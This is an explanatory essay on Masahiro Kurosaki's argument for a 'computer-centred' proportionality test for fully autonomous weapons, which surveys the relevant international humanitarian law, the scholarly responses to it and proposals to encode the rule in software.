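# Masahiro Kurosaki on fully autonomous weapons and the proportionality test in targeting

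## The proportionality rule and the origins of the chapter

Masahiro Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law, asked in a 2020 book chapter whether the law of targeting must remain centred on human decision-makers once weapons can decide on attacks by themselves. He answered that the law is human-centred because of its history, and that lawyers should explore an alternative. Jensen quotes this passage in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020).

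International humanitarian law (IHL), which many military lawyers call the law of armed conflict (LOAC), governs conduct in armed conflict. Targeting law is the part of IHL that governs what an armed force may attack, and how. Kurosaki's chapter, "Towards the Special Computer Law of Targeting", concentrates on one targeting rule, the proportionality test, which forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain. Governments do not dispute that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about how a machine could comply. The member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they discuss such systems, reaffirmed in 2019 that IHL applies, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025).

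### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The written rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. They cover every "attack", which Article 49 defines as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence.

Distinction is the duty to tell military targets from civilian ones and to direct operations only against the military ones (Articles 48 and 52). An object counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time, so its status can change from one hour to the next. Kurosaki, in *科学技術・イノベーションと国際安全保障法制* (2022), a Japanese survey of the law on autonomous weapons, points out that a civilian building may therefore meet the definition while a military installation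 may not. People can be just as hard to classify. Some combatants may lawfully fight in ordinary local clothes as long as they carry their arms openly, a soldier who clearly surrenders is no longer a target, and civilians are targets only while they take a direct part in the fighting. In case of doubt, the attacker must treat a person as a civilian.

Civilians often live or work close to lawful targets and can be harmed when those targets are attacked. The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected incidental death, injury or damage "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

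Article 57 adds the precautions. The parties must take constant care to spare civilians throughout their military operations. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching an attack that would fail the proportionality test. If it later becomes clear that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack. The attacker must also warn civilians where circumstances permit and, where several targets offer a similar advantage, pick the one that endangers civilians least. According to an ICRC factsheet, an attack that passes the proportionality test is lawful only if the attacker has also taken all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce the harm.

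The Protocol's provisions differ in how they identify who owes these duties, which matters a good deal when a machine is involved. Article 48 addresses "the Parties to the conflict", meaning the belligerents. Article 57(2)(a) addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", words that most naturally describe people. The clauses on constant care and on cancelling an attack do not specify who must carry out those duties.

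The Protocol is a treaty, so it binds only the states that joined it. By June 2025, 175 states had done so, according to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, which lists the United States, Iran and Pakistan as having signed without ratifying, and Israel, India and Turkey as never having signed. Their absence makes little difference for proportionality, because the rule also exists as customary law, the unwritten law that arises from the general practice of states. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, a chapter of the Red Cross study of customary law, found that state practice establishes the rule for both wars between states and internal conflicts.

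### The parts of the test

Gillard (2018), writing for the London think tank Chatham House, calls the essence of the rule uncontroversial but says it is hard to determine what belongs on each side of the comparison and how to balance the two. The essay *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, gives legal advisers a useful guide to the rule's elements.

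On the civilian side, the attacker counts expected deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, but not inconvenience or fear that falls short of terror. A growing number of lawyers also treat the loss of function in computer infrastructure as damage, even where nothing is physically broken.

The expected military advantage must be concrete and direct, but the attacker may consider the attack as a whole. The Lieber Institute essay gives the example of a force that strikes air defences in one area to make the enemy expect an offensive there, while the real offensive comes elsewhere. The advantage lies in drawing enemy forces to the wrong place, and destroying the air defences matters little in itself, so someone who could see only the radar site would miss most of the strike's value. According to the essay, however, an attacker may not extend the assessment to a whole campaign by weighing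 its total civilian harm against its strategic gain.

The rule prohibits civilian harm that is "excessive" in relation to the anticipated military advantage, but it sets no numerical ratio. A strike that kills six combatants and seven civilians is not disproportionate merely because more civilians died. Killing the commander of a major enemy unit could justify considerable civilian harm, while killing a few soldiers far from the front might not justify any civilian deaths. Kurosaki adopts a formula from a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, under which harm is excessive when there is a significant imbalance between it and the anticipated advantage. This mostly restates the problem, since lives and military advantage share no common unit. Kurosaki also insists that extensive civilian harm is not necessarily excessive, and rejects as mistaken an ICRC commentary on the Protocol that suggests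 otherwise.

The last element is time. "Expected" and "anticipated" both refer to the future, so lawyers judge the decision by what the attacker knew or should have known beforehand, and the outcome matters only as evidence of that. A strike can therefore have been unlawful when the commander ordered it even if it killed nobody, or lawful even if it killed many. Military manuals follow the same approach. The US manual ties the assessment to the information available to the decision-maker at the time, and under the Canadian manual, assessors should allow for the urgent and difficult circumstances in which commanders decide.

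### The reasonable commander

A forward-looking test needs a standard for how good the forecast has to be. That standard usually comes from *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), a trial judgment of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994, and prosecutors charged him over a long campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's civilians. The judges set out the law before turning to the facts.

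Under paragraph 58, the attacker first verifies that the target is military. The commander then considers whether the strike would be expected to cause excessive civilian harm, and if so the attack should not go ahead. To review that decision afterwards, the judges imagine "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position and ask if that person, using the available information sensibly, could have foreseen excessive civilian casualties. If so, the attack was disproportionate. Lawyers call this the standard of the reasonable commander. A commander who honestly misjudged the situation can still fall short of it, though it does not require perfect foresight.

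The judges in Galić wrote "person" in the decisive sentence. Kurosaki cites the same paragraph for the "reasonable military commander", and he takes the targeting rules to presuppose a human who can perceive and judge changing circumstances. Much of his subject depends on that presupposition. Galić offers little support for accepting or rejecting it, because the judges were deciding a case about snipers and mortars and had no reason to ask whether the observer must be human.

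Paragraph 59 adds that, to convict an individual, the prosecution must prove that the accused launched the attack wilfully, knowing of circumstances that gave rise to the expectation of excessive casualties. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, is stricter. It requires that the attacker knew the harm would follow and that the harm was "clearly" excessive. A disproportionate attack can therefore be unlawful without anyone having committed a war crime.

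### Autonomous weapons and responsibility

There is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. The ICRC calls a weapon autonomous if it has autonomy in two "critical functions", selecting targets and attacking them. The British government has objected that this focus is too narrow, and that human control depends on safeguards across a weapon's whole life. Jensen uses a looser definition, under which a system is autonomous if it has an encoded goal and can act on its surroundings to pursue it, and such a system may still be under human control.

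Kurosaki uses "fully autonomous" only for weapons where humans take no part in the decision to attack. He distinguishes them from the "fire and forget" missiles that many armed forces already use, which follow a target by themselves after a human decides to launch them. In his account, international law does not prohibit autonomy as such. He also notes that a fully autonomous weapon remains a means of fighting used by a party to the conflict and does not become a party itself.

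The definition makes the line look easier to draw than it is. The Israeli Harpy NG, which Jensen discusses, can circle over an area for up to nine hours and strike radar systems that match set parameters. A person chooses the area and the type of target, and the machine finds the particular radar. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that target selection narrows a pool of candidates over many stages, and that even a genuinely autonomous system does not fully automate this process. If that is right, "fully" can describe the last decision in the process but hardly the whole of it. Kurosaki put "fully autonomous" in quotation marks in his title.

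Two duties from the Protocol recur throughout the debate about these weapons. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This weapons review takes place before any particular battle. The duty of constant care in Article 57(1) is wider than the duties that attach to a single attack, because it covers military operations generally.

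State responsibility is the liability of a state, as distinct from any individual, for a breach of international law. The accountability gap is the worry that nobody will be answerable for an unlawful attack that a machine decides on. Under the standard in the Galić judgment, a criminal court needs a person who launched the attack wilfully and with knowledge, and a commander who switched on a system hours earlier may have known nothing of the strike. A claim against the state does not require such a person. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, therefore locates the conceptual difficulties in individual responsibility and finds that military AI raises no unique issue for state responsibility. There could still be a serious problem of evidence, because a breach may be very hard to prove from the records of an opaque system.

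### Kurosaki and the history of the chapter

Kurosaki came to the subject through state responsibility. From 2018 to 2021 he ran a publicly funded research project on its role in making belligerents comply with IHL, with cyber operations and autonomous weapons as the test cases. In his final report to the funder, *The Contemporary Significance of State Responsibility in Ensuring Compliance*, Kurosaki (2022) explains that he chose this focus because scholars had written a vast amount on the criminal liability of individuals under IHL and very little on the liability of states.

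He was then at the National Defense Academy of Japan, which trains the country's future officers. According to Lawfare's author page *Masahiro Kurosaki*, he joined as a lecturer in 2008, became an associate professor in 2011 and a professor in 2022, and left in 2026; he now teaches at the Tohoku University School of Law. His own web page also lists a doctoral course at the University of Tokyo and visiting fellowships at Leiden and the US Naval War College. He translated into Japanese the ICRC's guidance on when civilians take a direct part in hostilities, one of the harder questions in the law of distinction.

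Besides teaching, Kurosaki chairs a study group on international law at the Ministry of Defense, has at times represented Japan in negotiations on human rights and humanitarian law, and has testified before a parliamentary committee. The government he advises has declared that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, though it sees security value in weapons with some autonomy.

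The chapter began as a talk on "fully" autonomous weapons and proportionality that Kurosaki gave at the Lieber Institute's *Workshop on Necessity & Proportionality in International Peace and Security Law*, held at West Point on 29 and 30 October 2018. According to his report to the funder, he asked how international law could regulate states when it is difficult to hold a human responsible. He concentrated on the practical problems of regulating computer algorithms internationally when governments keep military information secret, and of making weapons reviews meaningful. The audience included legal scholars, serving officials, retired soldiers and specialists from human rights groups. Afterwards the organisers invited him to write for the book based on the workshop.

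*Toward the Special Computer Law of Targeting* appeared as a preprint in January 2019 on SSRN, an online archive where scholars post papers before publication. Oxford University Press published the chapter on 5 October 2020 in Kreß and Lawless's *Necessity and Proportionality in International Peace and Security Law*, volume 5 of the Lieber Studies series. The chapter's title begins with "Towards" in the book and "Toward" in the talk and preprint. It is chapter 13 of 14, in the part on the law of armed conflict. Chapter 11, by Stefan Oeter, covers the forecasting problems raised by the words "may be expected" and "anticipated".

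## Kurosaki's argument in his own words and later accounts

This account of Kurosaki's chapter relies on the publisher's abstract in Kreß and Lawless, two sentences that Jensen quotes, and a 2022 note in which Kurosaki summed up his thesis. His 2022 article and his report to his research funder discuss the same problems at greater length, but points found only in those two texts may not be in the chapter.

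### The thesis

Kurosaki calls the usual way of applying the proportionality test "commander-centric", because it takes a human commander's judgement as its model. He grants that states and international criminal courts have strongly supported and developed this approach, especially since the Second World War, but he considers it "nothing more than a product of the time". In the sentence that Jensen quotes, Kurosaki writes that the whole human-centred paradigm is only an outcome of the law's history and "does not exist a priori". He presumably means that the idea of a law of war does not itself require a human to do the weighing.

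Jensen presents the sentence as a reply to the ICRC. In a 2019 paper on AI in armed conflict, the ICRC argued that the targeting rules require the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to judge each situation, and that any AI system must leave combatants able to do so. Kurosaki gave his West Point talk in 2018, so he was probably arguing against more than that one paper.

Kurosaki proposes replacing the commander-centred approach with a "computer-centered" one, fitted to the defining characteristics of fully autonomous weapons. According to the abstract in Kreß and Lawless, this approach should make the most of the machines' potential and make the law more responsive to changing battlefields. In his view, lawyers may look for such an approach so long as fully autonomous weapons show the potential to protect the victims of war better than human soldiers do. He adds that he does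 not deny humans a role in regulating these weapons overall. People would presumably still design, review and deploy them, but the human commander would no longer be the model for the proportionality judgement.

Kurosaki's own summary of the chapter, in note 10 of the 2022 article, is broader than the abstract, which confines the proposal to targeting. He describes the chapter as a call to rebuild the law of armed conflict, which has had a human-centred structure, and to seek a distinctive law that makes full use of the technology's capacity to comply. In the same note he calls a project at the National Defense Academy a first step in this direction, although people still controlled the robots involved. Its engineers were developing a system to give the operators of remote-controlled robots a combined picture of their surroundings.

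Neither the abstract nor the note specifies what a computer-centred proportionality rule would require. Such a rule might replace the word "excessive" with a numerical limit, or it might keep the word and change how a reviewer decides whether a machine has complied with it, which would be a very different law.

### Three problems from the 2018 talk

Kurosaki raised three practical problems at West Point that any such law would have to solve.

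The first was secrecy, which is an obstacle to any international regulation of algorithms. In his report to the funder, Kurosaki does not explain why states are so reluctant to disclose their algorithms, but one reason is clear in the case of proportionality. A program that applies the test must specify, in some form, how much civilian harm an armed force will accept for a given military gain. An enemy who learned this could work out how many civilians to keep near a target to prevent an attack on it. Governments therefore have a legitimate reason to hide this part of the program, even though it is the part other governments would most need to inspect.

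He also asked how to make weapons reviews meaningful. Article 36 leaves the review to the state that wants the weapon, so a government can find it lawful after very little testing. Review is harder if the system has to apply a rule as open-ended as proportionality, because the reviewers would have to decide what counts as a correct answer before they could measure how often the system is right.

The remaining problem was how to hold a state responsible when it is hard to blame any human. In his research plan, Kurosaki notes that interest had shifted from punishing commanders or developers towards the state's own duties, such as weapons review and due diligence (reasonable care to prevent a violation). A state could then be in breach simply by testing a system carelessly. Other states might respond under the general rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed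 in 2001. They might also rely on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, in which states undertake to respect the Conventions and ensure that others respect them.

Kurosaki links this to a change in the purpose of state responsibility. He explains that it used to consist mainly of compensation owed to the injured enemy, as in the Hague Convention of 1907. Since the 1990s, lawyers have increasingly treated it as a way to make belligerents obey the law, and as owed to the international community as a whole. That purpose suits autonomous weapons because a faulty program will repeat its mistake until someone corrects it, and compensation alone does not fix the program. He also warns against assuming that the general rules fit every field of law equally well.

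Secrecy makes the other two problems harder. To show that a state was careless, a claimant would need the state's test records and probably its code, which it is least willing to release.

### The 2022 article

In 2022 Kurosaki outlined the debate in a Japanese operations research journal. For Kurosaki, the central legal question is whether a machine that judges independently of humans can comply with international law at least as well as a person.

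Kurosaki reads the existing targeting rules as presupposing a human judge, and he did not think the AI of 2022 could replace one. He called it a black box because it could not show how it had reached a decision, and he regarded "explainable AI" as a hope for future research. Better software alone would not be enough, because a weapon also needs sensors that can register what is happening and robotics that connect the sensors to the software. He concludes that using such a weapon may violate international law unless the whole system can predictably and reliably reach the level of a reasonable commander.

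The article thus measures machines against the standard that the chapter tries to relativise. The two positions are compatible if the article describes current law and the chapter proposes a different law for the future. But someone who had read only the article would think Kurosaki a fairly cautious writer who mainly wants engineers to prove their systems reliable.

He also reports how opponents of a ban reply. They say that no state that takes the law seriously would let its commanders use an unpredictable weapon, because the commanders would face prosecution for war crimes. They also say that autonomy does no damage by itself, so the responsible person is whoever chose to mount a particular weapon on the system and use it. The first reply assumes that commanders would recognise an unreliable system before using it, which is doubtful if nobody can explain how the system decides.

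Kurosaki sees the debate as a stalemate between pessimists and optimists about technology. He joins neither camp, but he accepts the optimists' main point that people also make mistakes and that future machines might protect the innocent from the "fog of war" better than people can. He proposes getting past the stalemate by having states that use such systems keep testing and improving them.

### Weapons review after deployment

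Kurosaki regards the Article 36 weapons review as a breakthrough because it applies in peacetime and covers research and development. However, Article 36 requires a review only before a weapon enters service, and Kurosaki argues that this is too early to stop reviewing a system that learns.

Kurosaki reasons that improving such a system depends on its record in the field. Engineers have to collect and analyse data on how the deployed system behaved, modify the system, and then repeat the process. They also have to deal with biases hidden in the data, weak points in communications, and enemies who attack the sensors. A certificate issued before the first deployment provides little information about a system that has since gone through several of these rounds. Kurosaki borrows the phrase "the entire life cycle of the weapons system" from a proposal that Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea,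 the United Kingdom and the United States made in March 2022.

He admits that such a wide and continuing review is hard to derive from Article 36. He therefore looks to the interpretation of the Protocol's other provisions and the development of customary law, and refers readers to his 2020 essay on autonomous weapons and the duty of constant care. He also links the review to that duty by using the same Japanese word for "constant" in both.

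It is sensible to look to the duty of constant care, because it continues beyond a single attack. But the duty is very general and does not specify how often a government should repeat a review, which software changes should trigger one, or whether to withdraw the weapon in the meantime. A lawyer could try to fill the gap by treating every retrained system as a "new weapon" under Article 36, but a system updated weekly would then need a full legal review every week. Kurosaki's proposal is more convincing as a case for a new duty than as a reading of states' existing duties.

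He adds that reliable systems need a steady supply of semiconductors and other critical goods, a condition lawyers seldom discuss. He therefore links compliance to Japan's economic security law of May 2022 and asks whether subsidies for domestic production would be consistent with world trade rules.

### From history to reform

The chapter's argument can be set out in five steps. Each appears in the abstract in Kreß and Lawless, but the arrangement here is a reconstruction.

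1. A fully autonomous weapon can decide independently in targeting, so lawyers should not take a human decision-maker for granted.
2. Human dignity has not supplied a convincing legal reason to insist on one.
3. The commander-centred test is a product of history.
4. The law of armed conflict aims to protect the victims of war, and machines may come to do this better than soldiers.
5. Lawyers may therefore seek a targeting law designed for machines.

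The third step proves less than its prominence suggests. The fact that a rule has a historical origin means it could have been different, but doesn't show that it should be. The proportionality rule also has a historical origin, and its text in the Protocol dates only from 1977, so the same reasoning would count equally against the protection of civilians, which Kurosaki wants to strengthen. A practice can also begin by accident and survive for good reasons. For example, when a commander has weighed the lives personally, a court can ask that commander to explain the decision.

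Kurosaki's historical argument does answer the claim that the law of war is human-centred by nature, but the ICRC's position does not depend on that claim. The ICRC reads the existing rules as requiring human judgement, and a rule can bind states even if they could have written a different one. Kurosaki agrees in his 2022 article that today's rules presuppose a human. His historical argument therefore works best as a case for changing the law. It does little to support Jensen's view that the current rules already allow a machine to make the proportionality assessment.

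The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which combines a claim about the law's purpose with a forecast about technology. The claim about purpose has support among governments. In a 2019 speech that Jensen quotes, Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Defense Department, said that enhancing human control is not in itself an aim of the treaties. In Ney's view, their aims are distinction, proportionality and precautions, and human control is at most a useful means to these. But protecting victims cannot be the law's only purpose, because the proportionality rule lets an attacker kill civilians when the expected military gain is large enough. Kurosaki's wish to serve the needs of changing battlefields could also conflict with protection, since an armed force may value faster decisions that leave civilians no safer.

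Comparing machines with soldiers is also difficult because finding out which protects victims better would mean looking at many attacks together, while the proportionality test applies to each attack separately. If a machine halved civilian deaths over a year but launched a few strikes that no reasonable commander would have ordered, those strikes would still be unlawful under present law. A special law might tolerate them because of the overall reduction in deaths, but that would be a much larger change than letting a machine judge proportionality instead of a human.

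Even if the fourth step is right, the fifth does not automatically follow. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, shares Kurosaki's optimism and expects machines eventually to comply with IHL better than soldiers ever have. He argues that critics compare the machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his anger. But Heller expects machines to comply with existing law, and if they can, it is unclear why they would need a special law.

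To complete the argument, Kurosaki would need a case in which the commander-centred test gives the wrong result for a machine. One might arise because a machine has no life of its own to protect. A reviewer makes allowance for a soldier under fire, who may have to decide quickly, but a machine could wait, look again and risk destruction. Holding it to the standard of a reasonable commander might then be too lenient. A special law based on this difference would be stricter than the present one and easier to defend than a law that relaxed the rules to suit machines.

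### Human dignity

The second step matters because the objection from dignity does not depend on how well machines perform. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, separates the two issues in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017). He first asks "can they do it?" and then argues that the right to dignity must also be considered. In an earlier passage that Heller quotes, Heyns wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it is more accurate than people, and that a human being should decide afresh each time.

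Heller replies that an autonomous weapon carries out targeting rules that people programmed into it and does not really decide anything, so a human has decided to kill, only earlier. This answers the charge that no human decided, but it does not meet Heyns's demand for a fresh decision in each case. It also conflicts with the first step of Kurosaki's argument, which treats the weapon as an "independent decision maker". If Heller is right, the law can keep its human decision-makers, who would be found among the people who program and deploy the weapon.

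A newer version of the objection bears more directly on a law designed to maximise compliance. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that machines may follow the rules better than people. They point out that the law of war permits force against lawful targets but does not require it. A commander with a lawful target and an acceptable estimate of civilian harm may still let the enemy go. They regard this freedom to hold back as fundamental to human dignity and to humanity in war, and fear that autonomous weapons would systematically use all the force the law allows.

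Kurosaki could answer that programmers can build in restraint by setting the limit on civilian harm well below what the law permits. That would save lives, but it would not preserve the individual choice that Shany and Shereshevsky value. Heller doubts that such choices do much good overall. He considers compassion irrelevant to compliance with IHL and thinks that stress and anger in combat do far more harm than compassion prevents. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about whether a merciful decision has value beyond the lives it spares.

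In the chapter's abstract, Kurosaki rejects dignity as a legal ground for human-centred targeting, saying that it has failed to offer convincing reasons in international legal debate. In a note to the 2022 article, he mentions the complaint that leaving life and death to machines takes the humanity out of war. He classes this as an ethical problem, separate from the ability to comply with the law, and does not pursue it.

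The line between ethics and law is less clear than that note implies. Human Rights Watch bases its objection on the Martens Clause, a provision of IHL that protects people by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific treaty rule exists. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would violate both parts of the clause. Shany and Shereshevsky find some support for a duty of human control in the general principles of IHL, and more in human rights law. Their argument is open to dispute, but Kurosaki would have to answer it on legal grounds.

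His own writings also give dignity a larger place than the abstract does. In the report to his funder, Kurosaki says that IHL developed, alongside human rights law, to protect human dignity in armed conflict. In the 2022 article he calls the protection of victims "one aspect" of making war more humane, which allows for others. He can still hold, as the second step of his argument requires, that dignity protects people from certain kinds of harm without restricting who decides to inflict it.

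## Whether a machine can judge proportionality: legal argument and technical work

In an invented example, an armed force is considering a strike on an enemy ammunition truck near a market. The strike has a 90% chance of killing one civilian and a 10% chance of killing twenty, so the expected number of deaths is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9. A program permits the strike if the expected deaths do not exceed its score for the military advantage. It therefore permits the strike if the score is 3 and forbids it if the score is 2.5.

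The probabilities and death tolls are estimates. Better blast models and better information about the market can improve them, and the results of many strikes can show whether they were accurate. A small change in an estimate can change the decision. Even with a score of 3, the program would forbid the strike if the chance of twenty deaths rose from 10% to 11%.

A computer can do the arithmetic, but people must supply the score for military advantage, because it is the number of civilian deaths they are willing to accept for destroying the truck. No sensor can measure whether that number should be 3 or 2.5. People must also make the program's other valuations, which are easier to miss. The program ignores injuries and damaged buildings, which count under the law. It also treats a one-in-ten chance of killing twenty people as equal to killing two people for certain, though a cautious commander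 might not. If it used the most likely outcome instead, a single death, it would permit the strike at either score. Article 51 refers to the harm an attack "may be expected" to cause but does not specify which calculation to use.

Legal argument can establish whether a human must make these valuations for each attack. A system design can show that programmers are able to express the rule in code. Only tests can show whether a machine's judgements are reliable.

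### Whether people can decide in advance

In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (2016), Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because the law requires a fresh decision each time. Lieblich presented the argument to government experts in Geneva in April 2016, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*.

Lawyers once saw war as a contest between equal states, but Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that an advanced army today often fights armed groups in places with no accountable government. Such an army holds power over individual civilians much as a government agency does, so they would hold it to the basic rules of administrative law. Under those rules, officials must consider each case on its facts and may not commit themselves to a decision beforehand. Lieblich likewise reads the duty of constant care in Article 57 as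 a duty to keep exercising discretion until the last moment before firing. A weapon that follows a program written earlier can't exercise that discretion.

He gives two reasons for the duty. People deserve to have someone consider their particular case, and officials make better decisions in the long run if they keep adjusting to circumstances they could not foresee. The second reason is partly a prediction, so evidence about machines could undermine it, whereas the first does not depend on results.

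Lieblich admits that IHL does not refer directly to administrative law, so a state could accept Article 57 in full and still reject his reading. His conclusion also applies only as long as machines lack "true" discretion, which he thinks requires something like the human ability to reflect on one's own reasoning, and it would be hard to test a machine for that ability.

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher had defended the opposite view in 2013. They argued that people exercise discretion earlier, when they program the weapon and when a commander decides to launch it. For proportionality, a person could set the maximum civilian harm for each type of target. The limit could be very low, or the commander could adjust it as the battle changed. In the invented strike, the commander might set the limit at 2.5 before launch, and the weapon would calculate harm of 2.9 and not fire. Leaving the machine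 only to estimate harm is sensible, but it works badly when a target's value depends on a wider plan that changes after launch. In a passage that Heller quotes, Schmitt himself thought it unlikely that machines would soon make robust assessments of military advantage.

Lieblich replies that commanders who cannot predict what a weapon will do have not really judged the attack, but that a weapon whose behaviour they can predict exactly must be too simple to meet the complex standards of international humanitarian law. The second claim is doubtful, because a commander may know the limits of a weapon's behaviour without knowing which target it will hit.

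Sebastian Wuschka argued on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, that machines cannot assess proportionality and that using autonomous weapons must therefore always break the law. Rebecca Crootof replied there in *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015). She accepted that the machines of the time could not make the assessment but rejected his conclusion. She argued that an autonomous weapon is still a weapon, so the standard of the reasonable commander applies to the person who authorises its use. In her example, a commander who launches the radar-hunting Harpy knows the area, the time limit and the type of target, and can judge proportionality beforehand.

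However, Crootof requires the commander to determine first that any action the weapon might take within that area and time would comply with the rule. A commander could often do this for radars in a desert but hardly for vehicles in a city, where one possible target may be next to a school. Crootof advises against long unsupervised missions and unfamiliar environments for much the same reason. Her argument shows how a weapon can be lawful without judging proportionality, so it does not directly support Kurosaki's idea of no longer centring the test on the human commander.

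Lieblich might not accept the desert case either. Even where there are no civilians, an attacker must notice whether an enemy soldier is out of the fight, and Lieblich thinks this takes some discretion.

Bassok (2020), in *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon*, questions the contrast between machines and soldiers. He argues that orders exist so that the soldiers who receive them need not weigh the matter again. Soldiers have to refuse only manifestly unlawful orders. If lawyers have already cleared a strike, the soldier who carries it out exercises no more administrative discretion than a machine would. Bassok sees the remaining difference as emotional, since a soldier may recoil from an order that the lawyers found acceptable. This is a good reply to the claim that everyone down to the person firing must exercise full discretion. It is a weaker reply if the duty falls on the commander, who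 still has to decide whether to give the order.

### Whether people judge any better

Jeroen van den Boogaard's *Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) concludes that autonomous weapons cannot assess proportionality by themselves at the operational or strategic level, where commanders plan whole campaigns. This does not rule out narrower tactical judgements. In a passage Heller quotes, van den Boogaard also illustrates the lack of a common unit for civilian harm and military advantage by describing an attacker who may have to compare the loss of vital civilian infrastructure with the destruction of one tank and its four soldiers.

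Elliot Winter, another lawyer whom Heller discusses, proposes to solve this by comparing the lives a strike is likely to cost with the lives it is likely to save. A score of 3 in the invented strike would then mean that destroying the truck saves three people. Heller objects that such conversions are not always possible and already contain value judgements. Someone would have to forecast how many people the ammunition would otherwise have killed, and then decide whether a soldier saved counts for as much as a civilian killed.

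Heller therefore concedes that machines will struggle to assess military advantage and to tell when harm is excessive. He replies that soldiers struggle too. A cruise missile can take up to fifteen minutes to arrive, and civilians may enter the area in the meantime. Soldiers on the spot often decide in a hurry, with confusing information. He adds that some cases are easy even for a machine, such as a strike on a target so important that only massive civilian harm would be excessive. Precise weapons should also cause less collateral damage and so raise fewer hard questions. That is probably true, but precision does not help a machine decide the hard cases that remain.

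His comparison needs evidence about how well people judge proportionality. *Unreliable Protection* (2020), an experimental study co-authored by Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, provides some by testing legal and moral experts, military officers and laypeople. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the sample included 289 academics from 11 countries and 234 officers. The researchers examined whether the experts agreed with one another, whether their answers varied with relevant factors, and whether they resisted bias.

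The experts and officers, unlike the laypeople, responded well to the relevant factors. But the experts did not reach reasonable agreement on how many civilian deaths were acceptable. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later philosophical article about the study, argues that this disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance.

This partly supports Heller, because if trained people disagree widely about the number, critics cannot treat human judgement as a fixed standard that machines fail to reach. The disagreement also makes it harder to show that a machine has succeeded. A program that always gave the same answer would be more consistent than the experts, but nobody could tell which experts it should agree with.

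### Writing the rule as a program

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022), a position paper for a computer science workshop, sketches a system that would apply the targeting rules itself. The authors did not build or test the system.

The design follows the steps a commander takes in planning an attack. The system lists the possible attacks and predicts the results of each, with their probabilities. It then scores those results for military advantage and civilian harm, and combines the scores with the probabilities to get expected values. Each attack has to pass a series of legal tests, including this one for proportionality:

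IH / MA ≤ p

IH is the expected incidental harm, MA is the expected military advantage, and p is the highest ratio of harm to advantage that is not excessive. The program in the invented strike uses this formula with p set at 1. An advantage score of 3 gives a ratio of about 0.97, which passes, and a score of 2.5 gives 1.16, which fails.

Kwik and colleagues divide the system into two parts. Neural networks, which learn from examples and are often hard to inspect, may handle prediction and scoring. The legal tests are written as explicit rules, so a reviewer can see which test an attack failed. Further tests check whether a treaty prohibits the attack, whether it serves the commander's goals, and whether a less harmful target offers a similar advantage.

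Human annotators would supply the values by scoring possible results of attacks for military advantage, civilian life and so on. A statistical model would learn from those scores and extend them to new situations. The commander's goals enter as minimum scores, and the threshold p has no assigned value. Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that human commanders do not represent harm or advantage as numbers, and that some functions, such as telling combatants from civilians, may still be very hard to build.

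The design shows that programmers can write the rule in a form a computer could apply. A reviewer could easily check that 1.16 is greater than 1, but the score of 2.5 would be harder to check because it would come from a model trained on annotators' opinions. If the annotators disagreed as much as the experts in *Unreliable Protection*, the model would probably learn a compromise that none of them had chosen.

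The formula for minimising harm selects the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, which may not be the attack with the least harm. Suppose one attack would kill four civilians for a military advantage scored at 8, and another would kill one civilian for an advantage scored at 1.5. The ratios are 0.5 and about 0.67, so the formula selects the attack that kills four. Kwik and colleagues rely on commanders' freedom to reject a precaution that would sacrifice too much military advantage. But commanders are also free to accept that loss, and the formula removes this choice.

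After the tests, the system ranks the lawful attacks by military advantage. This is close to the machine Shany and Shereshevsky fear, one that uses all the force the law allows. Their concern would remain even if the system did well in testing. Kwik and colleagues expect armed forces to add their own ethical and political limits, which could make such a system more restrained.

Other critics object to quantifying proportionality. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from a research centre in The Hague, criticises turning complex legal and ethical judgements into numeric thresholds. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) traces this practice to the Vietnam War and warns that relying too heavily on computer models could make civilian harm seem normal. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilian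 protection may decline if states accept probabilities in place of legal assessment. These warnings mostly concern systems that advise people, but they apply more strongly to a weapon that acts by itself.

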